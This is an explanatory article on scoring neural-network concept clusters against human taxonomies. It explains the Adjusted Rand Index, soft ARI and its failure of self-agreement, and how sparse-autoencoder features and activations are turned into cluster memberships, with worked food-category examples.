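# Comparing soft concept clusters in neural networks with human taxonomies: what the Adjusted Rand Index misses

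## Soft clusters, human taxonomies and the Adjusted Rand Index

Clustering means sorting items into groups by how alike they are, without using labels. Researchers use it to study how a neural network has organised what it learned. They group words, images or the network's internal signals by how the network represents them, then compare the groups with a classification that people use, called the reference taxonomy. The usual score for this comparison is the Adjusted Rand Index (ARI), which equals 1 when two groupings are identical and averages 0 when they match no better than chance.

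*A Computational Acquisition Model for Multimodal Word Categorization* (2022) lists the word groups formed by a network that learned from images and their captions. One group contains apple, banana and peach, but also turnip, gorilla and machete. A much larger group contains spinach, tomato, broccoli, lettuce, cherry, plum, cheese, shrimp, skillet and ladle. It looks more like "things in a kitchen" than any botanical or culinary class. The two groups match the human categories fruit and vegetable only partially at best, because the fruits are split between them and each group also includes vegetables.

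The model gives each word a probability of belonging to each group, but the printed list shows each word only once, under a single group. Human categories are also graded. In 1975 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked 209 English speakers to rate what psychologists call typicality, or how good an example of its category an item is, for several hundred items on a scale from 1 (most typical) to 7. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) counts 51 items under fruit and 56 under vegetable in her data. People can also be inconsistent about whether an item belongs to a category at all. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, had thirty students judge 540 pairs such as apple and fruit in two separate sessions. According to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*, people reversed their own answers up to 22 percent of the time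 on borderline items such as the olive.

### Hard, soft and overlapping groups

A hard partition puts every item in exactly one cluster. A soft partition, also called fuzzy or probabilistic, gives each item a degree of membership between 0 and 1 in every cluster, and each item's degrees sum to 1. In an overlapping clustering, membership is all-or-nothing, but an item may belong to several clusters or to none. The table shows a small membership matrix of each kind for the same four words, with invented numbers.

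| | Hard: fruit | Hard: vegetable | Soft: fruit | Soft: vegetable | Overlapping: fruit | Overlapping: vegetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| spinach | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 | 1 |
| tomato | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| mushroom | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

Tomato and mushroom have the same soft memberships here, even though tomato fits both categories well and mushroom, a fungus, fits neither well. Each word's memberships must sum to one, so both words get 0.5 in each category.

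*Comparing Hard and Overlapping Clusterings* (Horta and Campello, 2015) defines the kinds of clustering by the constraints on this matrix. A clustering is called possibilistic if the degrees may take any value between 0 and 1 and need not sum to one, so tomato could score 0.9 in both columns. The paper's definitions require every item to belong to at least one cluster to some degree, which rules out the mushroom's row of zeros in the overlapping matrix. Allowing such rows is more practical for neural networks, since an input may activate none of the signals under study.

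ARI only compares hard partitions, so a researcher with soft memberships has to harden them first, usually by keeping only each item's strongest cluster. Amodio, d'Ambrosio and colleagues (2015) point out in *Adjusted Concordance Index* that this loses information. In the table, for example, tomato at 0.55 and spinach at 0.97 are both labelled simply as vegetables.

Some studies never produce a soft partition. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words, from more than 40 models. They grouped the embeddings with k-means, which assigns each item to the cluster with the nearest centre, using as many clusters as there were human categories. They then scored the result with ARI and two measures from information theory. The distances between embeddings vary by degree, but k-means reduces them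 to one label per word before scoring.

### Why networks produce graded and overlapping groups

Most neurons in a network don't stand for a single concept, so a researcher can't read concept groups directly from them. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. Grouping texts by their most active neuron could therefore put Korean text in the same cluster as HTTP requests. The problem is common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, in which the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons.

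One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions in its internal activity. (A feature here is a direction or unit that responds to some property of the input, such as being in French.) *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed this account with small artificial networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which two features share one number, which is +1 when only the first is present and −1 when only the second is. If both are present, they cancel to 0, the same value as when neither is present, but this error is rare if the two features seldom occur together. With many features, a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it, so a network's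 response to "tomato" along a fruit direction is a matter of degree.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, simply because of the choice of axes. Shi and colleagues describe two features on perpendicular directions, one per neuron, and then rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

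A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that researchers train to pull overlapping features apart. Its encoder takes the list of activations h from one layer of the network under study and computes a much longer list, z = σ(Uh + b), in which most entries are zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original list from z as ĥ = Dz + c. U and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a simple function that sets small or negative values to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between h and ĥ while penalising or limiting the activity in z. Each column of D is a candidate feature direction, and the matching entry of z is its strength for the current input. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied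 the method to language models. In the second paper, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary. Later SAEs are far larger, and Shi and colleagues describe one for GPT-4 with 16 million entries. The entries may not be the network's own features, since an SAE can split one feature into several or let a specific feature absorb a general one.

If we treat an SAE's output as cluster memberships, those memberships are overlapping and graded. A single word can have a dozen nonzero entries of different sizes, and they need not sum to one.

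### From pairs of items to ARI

The calculation of ARI works on pairs of items. Among n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each grouping either puts the two members of a pair together or keeps them apart. Comparing two groupings gives four counts:

- a, the pairs together in both groupings
- b, the pairs together only in the first
- c, the pairs together only in the second
- d, the pairs together in neither

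The Rand index, which William Rand proposed in 1971, is the share of all pairs on which the two groupings agree:

Rand = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d)

Amodio and colleagues work through an example with four items. Grouping P puts items 1, 2 and 4 in one cluster and leaves item 3 alone. Grouping Q puts 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Of the six pairs, only 1–4 is together in both, so a = 1. The pairs 1–2 and 2–4 are together only in P, so b = 2, and 2–3 is together only in Q, so c = 1. The remaining pairs, 1–3 and 3–4, are apart in both, so d = 2. The Rand index is (a + d)/6 = (1 + 2)/6 = 0.5.

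Whether that is middling agreement depends on what two unrelated groupings would score, which is often high. Suppose each grouping has k clusters of equal size and many items. The probability that a pair is together in a given grouping is about 1/k, so two unrelated groupings agree on a pair with probability of about (1/k)² + (1 − 1/k)². This is 0.5 for two clusters and 0.82 for ten, and it would be 0.94 for 34, the number of human categories in Shani and colleagues' data. With many clusters, nearly all of the agreement comes from d, because most pairs are apart in any grouping. Horta and Campello note that the Rand index almost always exceeds 0.5, even for random clusterings, and Warrens and van der Hoef (2022), in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices*, put its usual range at about 0.70 to 1.00.

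In 1985 Lawrence Hubert and Phipps Arabie corrected for this with a general recipe:

adjusted index = (index − expected index) / (maximum index − expected index)

The expected value depends on what counts as a random clustering. Hubert and Arabie keep the number and sizes of the clusters in both groupings fixed and shuffle the items among them. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (Gates and Ahn, 2017) discusses this null model and others.

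Write M for the total number of pairs, a + b + c + d. The first grouping has a + b pairs together and the second has a + c, and shuffling changes neither total, because both depend only on cluster sizes. A pair that is together in the second grouping has a chance of (a + b)/M of also being together in the first after a shuffle. There are a + c such pairs, so the expected number of pairs together in both is

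expected a = (a + b)(a + c) / M

With the two totals fixed, the Rand index rises by 2/M for every extra pair together in both, so it makes no difference whether one corrects the Rand index or simply corrects a. The Rand index has its maximum of 1 when b and c are both zero. In terms of a, this corresponds to the average of the two totals, ½[(a + b) + (a + c)]. Putting these into the recipe gives

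ARI = [a − (a + b)(a + c)/M] / [½(2a + b + c) − (a + b)(a + c)/M]

Multiplying top and bottom by 2M and cancelling leaves a form that uses the four counts alone:

ARI = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

For the four items, the expected count is 3 × 2/6 = 1, and the actual count is also 1. The numerator is therefore zero, and so is ARI. The Rand index of 0.5 equals the chance level for clusters of these sizes.

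The food words do slightly worse. Take eight of them as an illustration: the network has apple, banana, peach and turnip in one group, and cherry, plum, spinach and tomato in the other. File the tomato as a vegetable, as a cook would, and the human categories have five fruits and three vegetables. The counts are a = 5, b = 7, c = 8 and d = 8. Shuffling would put about 5.6 pairs together in both groupings on average, more than the 5 that are there, and ARI is −0.08. A negative value means less agreement than chance would give. (Eight hand-picked words are no test of the model, of course.)

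Agreement is better in a larger example from Warrens and van der Hoef, who compare eight known classes of 336 proteins from the bacterium *E. coli* with four clusters from k-means. Of the 56,280 pairs of proteins, 13,398 are together in both groupings and 36,567 are apart in both, which gives a Rand index of 0.89. Shuffled groupings of the same sizes would average about 0.58, so the agreement beyond chance is roughly 0.30 out of a possible 0.42, and the ARI is 0.73.

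The protein comparison shows why the index has become so widely used. It counts pairs and ignores cluster names, so nobody had to decide which cluster corresponded to which class. This matters for neural networks, whose clusters come with numbers rather than labels such as "fruit". The index could also compare eight classes with four clusters, though a perfect 1 was impossible because some classes had to share a cluster. Readers can judge the score of 0.73 against a fixed chance level of 0, which the raw Rand index lacks.

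Large clusters dominate the ARI. The number of pairs in a cluster grows with roughly the square of its size, so a cluster twice as big has about four times the weight. Warrens and van der Hoef construct groupings with two clusters of 20 items and two of 8. The ARI is 0.90 if the large clusters match perfectly and the small ones are thoroughly mixed up, but 0.36 if the small ones match and the large ones are mixed up.

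### Three kinds of disagreement

A network's groups and a human taxonomy can differ over which items go together, how strongly an item belongs to its group, and whether it belongs to several groups at once. Grouping the turnip with the apples is a disagreement of the first kind. ARI is a reasonable measure of it because moving the turnip to the spinach's group changes the pair counts.

Differences in membership strength don't affect ARI unless they change a word's strongest cluster. In Rosch's ratings, an orange is a prototypical fruit and a squash is a poor example. If a network reversed this, with squash at the centre of its fruit cluster and orange barely inside, ARI would stay the same as long as fruit remained the strongest cluster for both words, because the same pairs of words would still be grouped together. This could happen in real models. Shani and colleagues found that language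 models recovered human category boundaries well above chance, but the similarity between a word and its category name followed human typicality ratings only weakly.

Multiple membership causes a different problem, because ARI requires each item to be in exactly one group. People may accept the tomato as both a fruit and a vegetable, but the reference partition can include it in only one of those categories. For the eight words above, ARI is −0.08 when the tomato is classed as a vegetable and −0.12 when it is classed as a fruit, even though the network and people's idea of a tomato are the same in both cases.

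## How different soft clusterings come to share one ARI score

Hardening can give items with very different memberships the same label. With K clusters, an item's largest membership can be anywhere from just above 1/K, when the item belongs almost equally to every cluster, to 1. With two clusters, a word is labeled "fruit" whenever its fruit membership is above 0.5. With ten clusters, a fruit membership of 0.11 is enough if the other nine memberships are all lower.

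As with the orange and the squash, ARI stays the same within these ranges and jumps only when a different cluster becomes an item's strongest. Each ARI value therefore corresponds to a continuous range of soft clusterings, some of which have little in common besides their labels.

With three or more clusters, hardening also hides which cluster came second. Suppose one clustering gives coconut 0.50 in fruit, 0.45 in nuts and 0.05 in vegetables, while another gives it 0.50 in fruit, 0.05 in nuts and 0.45 in vegetables. Hardening labels coconut "fruit" in both, although it is nearly a nut in the first and nearly a vegetable in the second.

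Amodio and colleagues credit this observation to Campello's *A fuzzy extension of the Rand index and other related indexes* (2007). They add that the Rand index can't be used to distinguish overlapping clusters from non-overlapping ones after hardening, and the same is true of ARI. To address this, Campello extended the Rand index and five related indices, including ARI, to score a fuzzy partition directly against a hard set of known classes.

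### Six foods and a perfect score

The table gives invented fruit memberships for six foods, one set for people and one for a model. Each food's fruit and vegetable memberships sum to 1, so an apple with 0.9 in fruit has 0.1 in vegetables.

| | Fruit membership, people | Fruit membership, model | Label after hardening, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.9 | 0.6 | fruit |
| orange | 0.9 | 0.9 | fruit |
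| tomato | 0.6 | 0.9 | fruit |
| carrot | 0.1 | 0.4 | vegetable |
| cabbage | 0.1 | 0.1 | vegetable |
| cucumber | 0.4 | 0.1 | vegetable |

After hardening, the two groupings are identical. Of the 15 pairs of foods, 6 are together in both groupings and 9 are apart in both, so ARI is 1.

The human and model memberships differ in which items are typical of the fruit cluster. For people, apple and orange are central and tomato is borderline. In the model, tomato is as central as orange, and apple is borderline. The vegetables show the same reversal, with cucumber borderline for people and carrot borderline in the model. A researcher who named the model's first cluster after its most central members, orange and tomato, might well call it something like "round and juicy" instead of "fruit".

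The correlation between people's and the model's fruit memberships is −0.5, which shows the reversal. Both sets of memberships average 0.8 over apple, orange and tomato. The differences from that average are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2 for people, and −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for the model. The products of these differences, item by item, add up to −0.03. Dividing by 0.06, the sum of squares for either set, gives −0.5. The correlation for the vegetables is also −0.5. Three items would be too few to estimate a correlation from real data, but here the numbers are known exactly.

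Correlating all six foods at once would hide the problem again. That correlation is about 0.73 because the three fruits are well above most of the vegetables in both sets, and this large shared difference outweighs the reversals within each group.

Many other memberships would also give a perfect score. A model that gave 0.51 to every fruit and 0.49 to every vegetable would have an ARI of 1 against the people in the table, and so would a model that gave 1 and 0, even though the first model barely distinguishes the two categories.

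Small changes near the boundary, by contrast, can change ARI a lot. Suppose people's fruit membership for tomato drops from 0.60 to 0.51. ARI stays at 1. If it drops to 0.49, tomato becomes a vegetable for people but remains a fruit in the model. Only 4 pairs are now together in both groupings, where shuffling would give 2.8 on average, and ARI falls to 0.32. In a list of several hundred words, one such flip would matter much less, but many words near the boundary could flip together if the researcher retrained the model or asked a different group of people.

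### A soft version of ARI

An obvious response is to compute ARI from the memberships themselves. Flynt, Dean and Nugent (2019), in *sARI*, proposed a way of doing this, which they call the soft adjusted Rand index. It starts from the table that cross-classifies the items, called a contingency table. For hard groupings, the cell in row r and column c holds the number of items that are in cluster r of the first grouping and cluster c of the second. For soft groupings, each item is divided among the cells by multiplying its memberships:

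p_rc = sum over all items i of (membership of i in r) × (membership of i in c)

Tomato, for example, has a membership in fruit of 0.6 for people and 0.9 in the model, with the rest in vegetable. It adds 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to the fruit–fruit cell, 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the cell for fruit among people and vegetable in the model, 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to the cell for vegetable among people and fruit in the model, and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 to the vegetable–vegetable cell. These sum to 1, so each item still counts once.

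The four pair counts follow from the squares of the table's entries. Write S for the sum of all squared cells, R for the sum of the squared row totals, C for the sum of the squared column totals and N for the number of items. Then

- a = ½(S − N)
- b = ½(R − S)
- c = ½(C − S)
- d = ½(S + N² − R − C)

For hard groupings these are the usual counts, because a cell with n items contains ½(n² − n) pairs. Flynt and colleagues use the same expressions when the cells contain fractions and put the results into the ordinary ARI formula, so sARI equals ARI when every membership is 0 or 1. Derek Anderson and colleagues had already published an index built from the same table and counts in 2010, and Horta and Campello include it in their survey of soft measures.

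Flynt and colleagues illustrate the index with 100 simulated points, 50 from each of two overlapping bell-shaped clouds (Gaussian distributions). They cluster the points by fitting a mixture of two Gaussians, which gives each point a probability of belonging to each cluster. Assigning each point to its more probable cluster puts 17 of the 100 in the wrong group and gives an ARI of 0.430 against the true groups. The sARI is 0.301.

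The difference arises because hardening gives full credit for all 83 correctly labelled points, including some that are barely on the right side of the boundary. With soft memberships, those points together lose about 9.1 of their 83 units of credit. The 17 misclassified points gain about 3.8 units because each has some membership in its true cluster. The total credit is therefore 77.7 instead of 83.

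Flynt and colleagues then move one cloud by 0.25, first towards the other and then away from it.

| Position of the clouds | ARI | sARI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 closer | 0.404 | 0.212 |
| original | 0.430 | 0.301 |
| 0.25 further apart | 0.513 | 0.388 |

When the clouds move closer together, the soft score falls by 0.089 and ARI by only 0.026. When they move apart, the soft score rises by 0.087 and ARI by 0.083. The changes in ARI are unequal because of where a few points happen to lie. Moving the clouds closer shifts many probabilities but mislabels only one more point, whose probability for the correct cluster falls from 0.533 to 0.447. Another point's probability falls from 0.671 to 0.574, which leaves its label and therefore ARI unchanged. Moving the clouds apart corrects the labels of several points that were close to the boundary.

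Flynt and colleagues ran a larger set of simulations that varied the separation between clusters on a scale from −1 (complete overlap) through 0 (just touching) to 1 (very distant). At each of 39 levels from −0.95 to 0.95, they generated 100 mixtures, clustered them and compared the result with the true groups. They repeated this for different numbers of clusters and variables. ARI and sARI were close at both ends of the scale, but sARI was lower on average at intermediate overlap, between about −0.6 and 0.05.

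With two clusters and three variables, sARI was higher than ARI in only 130 of the 3,900 runs (about 3.3 percent), and never by more than 0.03. This happens when the wrongly labelled points are unusually uncertain. In one such run, only two points had the wrong label, and one of them had probabilities of 0.504 and 0.496. ARI counted that point as a complete error and was 0.960, while sARI counted it as roughly half an error and was 0.970.

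Flynt and colleagues also compared two soft clusterings with each other by splitting eight variables into two sets of four and clustering the same items on each set. When the clusters overlapped heavily, both scores rose again because the clustering method, which was free to choose the number of clusters, increasingly chose a single cluster for both sets. Two groupings that each put everything in one cluster are identical, so they score 1 even though neither shows any structure. When the researchers fixed the number of clusters at two, agreement generally rose as the clusters became more separated, as expected.

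They conclude that hardening tends to make agreement look better than it is. But a lower sARI doesn't always mean that ARI overstated the agreement. Suppose the memberships are accurate probabilities, so that 70 percent of the points with 0.7 for a cluster really belong to it. Labelling all these points with that cluster is right 70 percent of the time, and ARI reflects this success rate. The products in sARI correspond to drawing each point's label at random with odds of 0.7 to 0.3, which is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time. The soft score is therefore lower even though the probabilities are accurate.

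### Uncertainty counted as disagreement

The food example exposes a more serious problem, which is that sARI lacks self-agreement, or reflexivity, for soft clusterings. A score should reach its maximum when a clustering is compared with itself, as ARI does for hard partitions. Otherwise, we can't tell how far a given score is from perfect agreement.

Take people's memberships and compare them with themselves. The fruit–fruit cell is the sum of the squared fruit memberships, 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.36 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 2.16. The total for each row and column is 3, so the two mixed cells are 0.84 each and vegetable–vegetable is again 2.16. The squares of the four cells sum to 10.74, which gives a = ½(10.74 − 6) = 2.37. The expected value is 2.4 and the maximum is 6, as for the hard labels. Hence

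sARI = (2.37 − 2.4) / (6 − 2.4) ≈ −0.01

Comparing people's memberships with themselves gives an sARI slightly below chance level. Comparing them with the model's memberships gives 1.98 in the fruit–fruit cell and 1.02 in each mixed cell, so a is 1.96 and sARI is about −0.12. The next table adds comparisons with a hard taxonomy that classes apple, orange and tomato as fruit and the other three items as vegetables.

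| Comparison | ARI after hardening | sARI |
|---|---|---|
| people with themselves | 1 | −0.01 |
| people with model | 1 | −0.12 |
| people with hard taxonomy | 1 | 0.20 |
| model with hard taxonomy | 1 | 0.20 |

sARI gives the hard taxonomy a higher score against people's memberships than it gives those memberships against themselves. A researcher who used sARI to choose among models would prefer one that gave tomato a membership of 1 in fruit over one that reproduced the human value of 0.6. Horta and Campello regard a measure as clearly flawed if it ranks any clustering above one identical to the reference.

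The last two rows show a different weakness. The human and model memberships get the same score against the hard taxonomy, although the values for apple and tomato are swapped. With a hard reference, the fruit–fruit cell is the sum of the three fruits' memberships in the fruit cluster. This is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6 for people and 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 for the model, which is 2.4 either way. Swapping memberships among items of the same class never changes sARI. So if the reference taxonomy supplies only labels, sARI is no better than ARI at detecting that a model misranks how typical each fruit is.

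Part of the problem in this example is that the list is short. The formula for a subtracts N to remove each item's pairing with itself. Each self-pairing adds exactly 1 to the sum of squared cells when memberships are hard, but less when they are soft. When people's grouping is compared with itself, apple adds (0.9² + 0.1²)² = 0.67 and tomato only 0.27. All six foods add 3.23, but the formula still subtracts 6. Horta and Campello give an even smaller example, with two items in separate clusters. If one grouping has hard memberships and the other moves a tenth of one item's membership into the other item's cluster, the formula gives −0.09 as the number of pairs together in both groupings.

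A longer list reduces this error, but people's memberships still don't score 1 against themselves. With 600 foods, a hundred for each row of the original table, they would score 0.19 against themselves, 0.10 against the model and 0.36 against the hard taxonomy. The scores are now positive, but their order is the same.

The deeper cause is that sARI multiplies memberships, which treats them as the probabilities of independent events. *Comparing Fuzzy Partitions* (Hüllermeier, Rifqi and colleagues, 2012) explains this problem for earlier soft versions of the Rand index, and the explanation also applies to sARI. When people's clustering is compared with itself, tomato adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to each mixed cell, as though it could be a fruit in one copy and a vegetable in the other. But the two copies are the same clustering, so tomato must be in the same cluster in both.

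Assuming independence can be unreasonable even within a single clustering. Hüllermeier and colleagues consider four points in a row between two clusters, with memberships of 3/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 in the left one. They interpret these numbers as uncertainty about where the boundary lies. It could be to the left of all four points, after the first, before the last, or to the right of all four, so the two middle points are always on the same side. Assigning each point independently would allow 16 arrangements instead of 4, including one with the outer points in one cluster and the inner points in the other.

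DeWolfe and Andrews (2023), in *Random Models for Fuzzy Clustering Similarity Measures*, compare this clustering with itself using two earlier indices. An index by Frigui and colleagues, which multiplies memberships directly, gives 0.51 out of a possible 1. Roelof Brouwer's index, which first rescales each point's memberships to the same length, gives 0.79. They note that the maximum of Brouwer's index decreases as the memberships become fuzzier.

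The sARI ceiling falls quickly as memberships soften. Suppose two clusters of equal size contain many items, and every item has a membership of t in its own cluster and 1 − t in the other. Two independent draws for the same item match with probability s = t² + (1 − t)². Putting this into the contingency table gives a self-comparison score of about (2s − 1)², or (2t − 1)⁴. Although a self-comparison involves no disagreement, the score is 0.92 when t is 0.99, 0.66 when t is 0.95, 0.41 when t is 0.9 and 0.13 when t is 0.8.

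The gap between ARI and sARI therefore can't be used to measure disagreement. In the food example, the gap is 1.12 when people are compared with the model, but it is already 1.01 when people are compared with themselves. Flynt and colleagues sensibly present sARI as a companion to ARI, not a replacement, but even together the two scores don't show whether a low sARI reflects different concepts or only soft boundaries.

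Their medical example is hard to interpret for this reason. They cluster 145 patients on three blood measurements, once with three clusters and once with nine. After hardening, the two solutions agree well, with an ARI of 0.799, but their sARI is only 0.459. Against the doctors' three diagnoses, the sARI is also lower than the ARI, at 0.602 versus 0.664 for the three-cluster solution and 0.381 versus 0.564 for the nine-cluster one. Flynt and colleagues attribute these drops to overlap between the clusters, which is plausible. But to judge how much the two solutions differ, one would also need the sARI of each solution with itself. If either score were around 0.5, then 0.459 would be close to the best one could expect.

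Dividing by the self-comparison score is not a reliable repair. Anderson and colleagues tried this in 2011 for their version of the index, dividing by the larger of the two self-comparison scores. This works tolerably for the list of 600 foods, where 0.10 divided by 0.19 is about 0.5, but for the original six, −0.122 divided by −0.008 is about 15. It is safer to use a soft score designed so that every clustering agrees perfectly with itself, such as the one Hüllermeier and colleagues propose.

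### When hardening does no harm

Hardening loses little if nearly all memberships are close to 0 or 1. Suppose every item has a membership of at least 0.98 in its strongest cluster, both for people and in the model. If an item has the same label in both, its two memberships in that cluster can differ by at most 0.02. The model could still reverse the human order of items within a cluster, for example by giving apple 0.98 and tomato 0.99, but a difference that small would seldom matter. In simulations by Flynt and colleagues, ARI and sARI were nearly equal when the clusters were far apart, which is consistent with this reasoning.

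Horta and Campello found something similar in real data. On 14 standard data sets, they scored fuzzy clusterings with their own soft index and hard k-means clusterings with ARI, and the two sets of scores were highly correlated. This suggests that a soft score and ARI often rate clusterings similarly on ordinary benchmark data. It doesn't show that the memberships were right, because the correlation compares only overall scores, not which items are central to a cluster.

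Hardening is also appropriate when the question is only about labels. A supermarket that uses a model to assign each product to one aisle will put the apple with the fruit whether its fruit membership is 0.6 or 0.9. An ARI of 1 then means that every pair of products shares an aisle exactly when it should. Hardening also suits a study that asks only whether a network's category boundaries match people's. Even in these cases, it is useful to check the top memberships before hardening, because if many are only 0.51, the score could change considerably when the model is retrained.

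## Getting cluster memberships out of a neural network

The food examples used invented memberships. A real network produces only activations. The analyst has to decide what to group, how to turn activations into degrees of membership and, when using an SAE, which dictionary of features to use. Any of these decisions can change the final score even if the network stays the same.

### What to group

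The most direct option is to group the inputs. The analyst runs each word or image through the network, records the activations at one layer and clusters them, as Shani and colleagues did with word embeddings. The resulting groups contain the same kind of items as a human taxonomy, so the analyst can compare the two without further conversion.

The drawback of clustering embeddings is that the distances between them depend on everything the layer encodes, including properties unrelated to the categories. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2024) examined activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. If the model had a single direction for "capital of", the vector from Austria to Vienna would be parallel to the vector from Switzerland to Bern. In the earliest layer, the two were far from parallel. The largest differences between words in that layer mainly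 followed word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three names. Clustering such embeddings might likewise separate "fig" from "pomegranate" because of their length, although both are fruits.

Li and colleagues removed the irrelevant directions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses group labels to find and keep the directions along which the groups differ most, relative to the variation inside each group. If an analyst took those labels from the human taxonomy and then scored the clusters against the same taxonomy, part of the agreement would come from the labels.

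Analysts can also group a network's internal parts. They can cluster neurons by the strength of the connections between them or by how often they are active together, but most neurons are polysemantic, so the groups are hard to name. SAE features are usually easier to interpret. Analysts can group them by the similarity of their decoder directions (each feature's column of D), usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They can also group features by co-activation, putting features together if they tend to fire on the same text.

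Li and colleagues grouped about 16,000 features from the middle of Gemma-2-2B by co-activation. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, cut each into at most four blocks of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and counted a feature as firing in a block if its activation exceeded 1. They computed how strongly each pair of features was associated across blocks, then applied spectral clustering, which divides a network of pairwise similarities so that links are strong within groups and weak between them. With two clusters, one contained features for code and mathematics and the other features for English prose. With three, the English cluster split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

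They tried five measures of association, and the choice matters more than it might seem. Suppose that in 10,000 blocks a "fruit" feature fires 1,000 times and an "apple" feature 50 times, always in a block where "fruit" also fires. Two unrelated features fire 50 times each and never together. The five measures give these values:

| Measure | What it computes | fruit and apple | unrelated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
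| Simple matching | share of blocks where both fire or neither does | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| Jaccard | blocks with both, divided by blocks with at least one | 0.05 | 0 |
| Dice | twice the blocks with both, divided by the sum of the two firing counts | 0.095 | 0 |
| Overlap | blocks with both, divided by the rarer feature's count | 1 | 0 |
| Phi | correlation between the two on–off patterns | 0.21 | −0.005 |

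Simple matching rates the unrelated pair as more alike than fruit and apple, because two rare features are nearly always inactive at the same time. The overlap coefficient gives a general feature and its special case a perfect score, while Jaccard gives them a low one. The choice of measure therefore affects whether apple is grouped under fruit. In the real data, all five measures recovered the code and mathematics cluster, so a division that coarse doesn't depend much on which one is used.

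Li and colleagues also clustered the features by decoder direction and compared the result with the co-activation clusters. The co-activation clusters based on the phi coefficient matched best. Their agreement with the decoder clusters was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. This rules out chance, but the two groupings could still differ considerably, because shuffled scores hardly vary with 16,000 features and even modest agreement would be many standard deviations above their average.

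### From groups of features to groups of inputs

Before comparing a cluster of features with a taxonomy of foods, the analyst has to work out which foods belong to the cluster. Li and colleagues did something similar to find out what their clusters were for. They ran 10,000 documents through the model and, for each block of 256 tokens, recorded the cluster with the highest proportion of its features firing. They then counted how often each cluster was recorded in each type of document, such as code or parliamentary proceedings.

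This gives each block a single label, so it is already a form of hardening. Keeping the proportions gives graded memberships instead. In general, let z_if be the activation of feature f on item i, and g_fk the membership of feature f in cluster k, which is 0 or 1 if the feature clusters are hard. The strength of cluster k on item i is then

s_ik = sum over all features f of z_if × g_fk

and dividing each s_ik by the item's total over all clusters gives memberships that sum to 1.

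Even this simple step requires choosing whether to adjust for cluster size. Suppose one cluster has 4,000 features, of which 400 fire on a passage, and another has 12,000, of which 900 fire. The first cluster is stronger by proportion, at 10 percent against 7.5, which gives the passage a membership of 0.57 in it. If we use raw counts instead, the second cluster is stronger and membership in the first falls to 0.31. The choice changes the passage's label, so it would affect ARI as well as any soft score.

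A taxonomy also lists "orange" once, whereas a language model produces different activations for it in every sentence, and in some sentences the word means the colour. The analyst has to either average the activations over many sentences or put every word into the same neutral sentence. Averaging over ordinary text would give "orange" some membership in a colour cluster, even if the model's activations always distinguish the fruit from the colour.

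### Turning activations into memberships

The table lists common ways of producing memberships. In the formulas, d_ik is the distance from item i to the centre of cluster k, z_ik is the activation for cluster k on item i, and the sums run over all clusters j.

| Method | Membership of item i in cluster k | Result | Analyst's setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | probability that item i came from the kth bell-shaped cloud | soft partition | number and shape of the clouds |
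| Fuzzy c-means | 1 / Σ (d_ik / d_ij)^(2/(m−1)) | soft partition | exponent m, above 1 |
| Softmax over distances | exp(−d_ik / T) / Σ exp(−d_ij / T) | soft partition | temperature T, above 0 |
| Normalised activations | z_ik / Σ z_ij | soft partition | which features to include |
| Threshold | 1 if z_ik is above θ, otherwise 0 | overlapping clustering | cut-off θ |

Mixture probabilities seem the most principled, since they come from a fitted statistical model, but they tend towards 0 and 1 when embeddings have many dimensions. Take two round clouds of equal weight and equal variance σ² in every dimension. The logarithm of the odds that an item came from the first is

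(d₂² − d₁²) / 2σ²

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the two centres. Squared distances add up over dimensions. If the item is closer to the first centre by a mere 0.01σ² per dimension, 1,000 dimensions give a total of 10σ², log-odds of 5 and a probability of 0.993. With 20 equally informative dimensions, the probability would be 0.525. Tomato could therefore be almost purely a vegetable in the full embedding and a borderline case after the analyst has compressed the data, a common step before clustering.

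Normalising activations discards their overall strength, which is why tomato and mushroom looked alike earlier. Activations of 0.06 and 0.04, which may be noise, give the same memberships as 6 and 4. If every activation is zero, the formula divides zero by zero and the item has no memberships. The analyst can avoid both problems by scaling each feature to a range from 0 to 1 and leaving out the division, but the resulting memberships are possibilistic, in Horta and Campello's terms, so they need a score that accepts such data.

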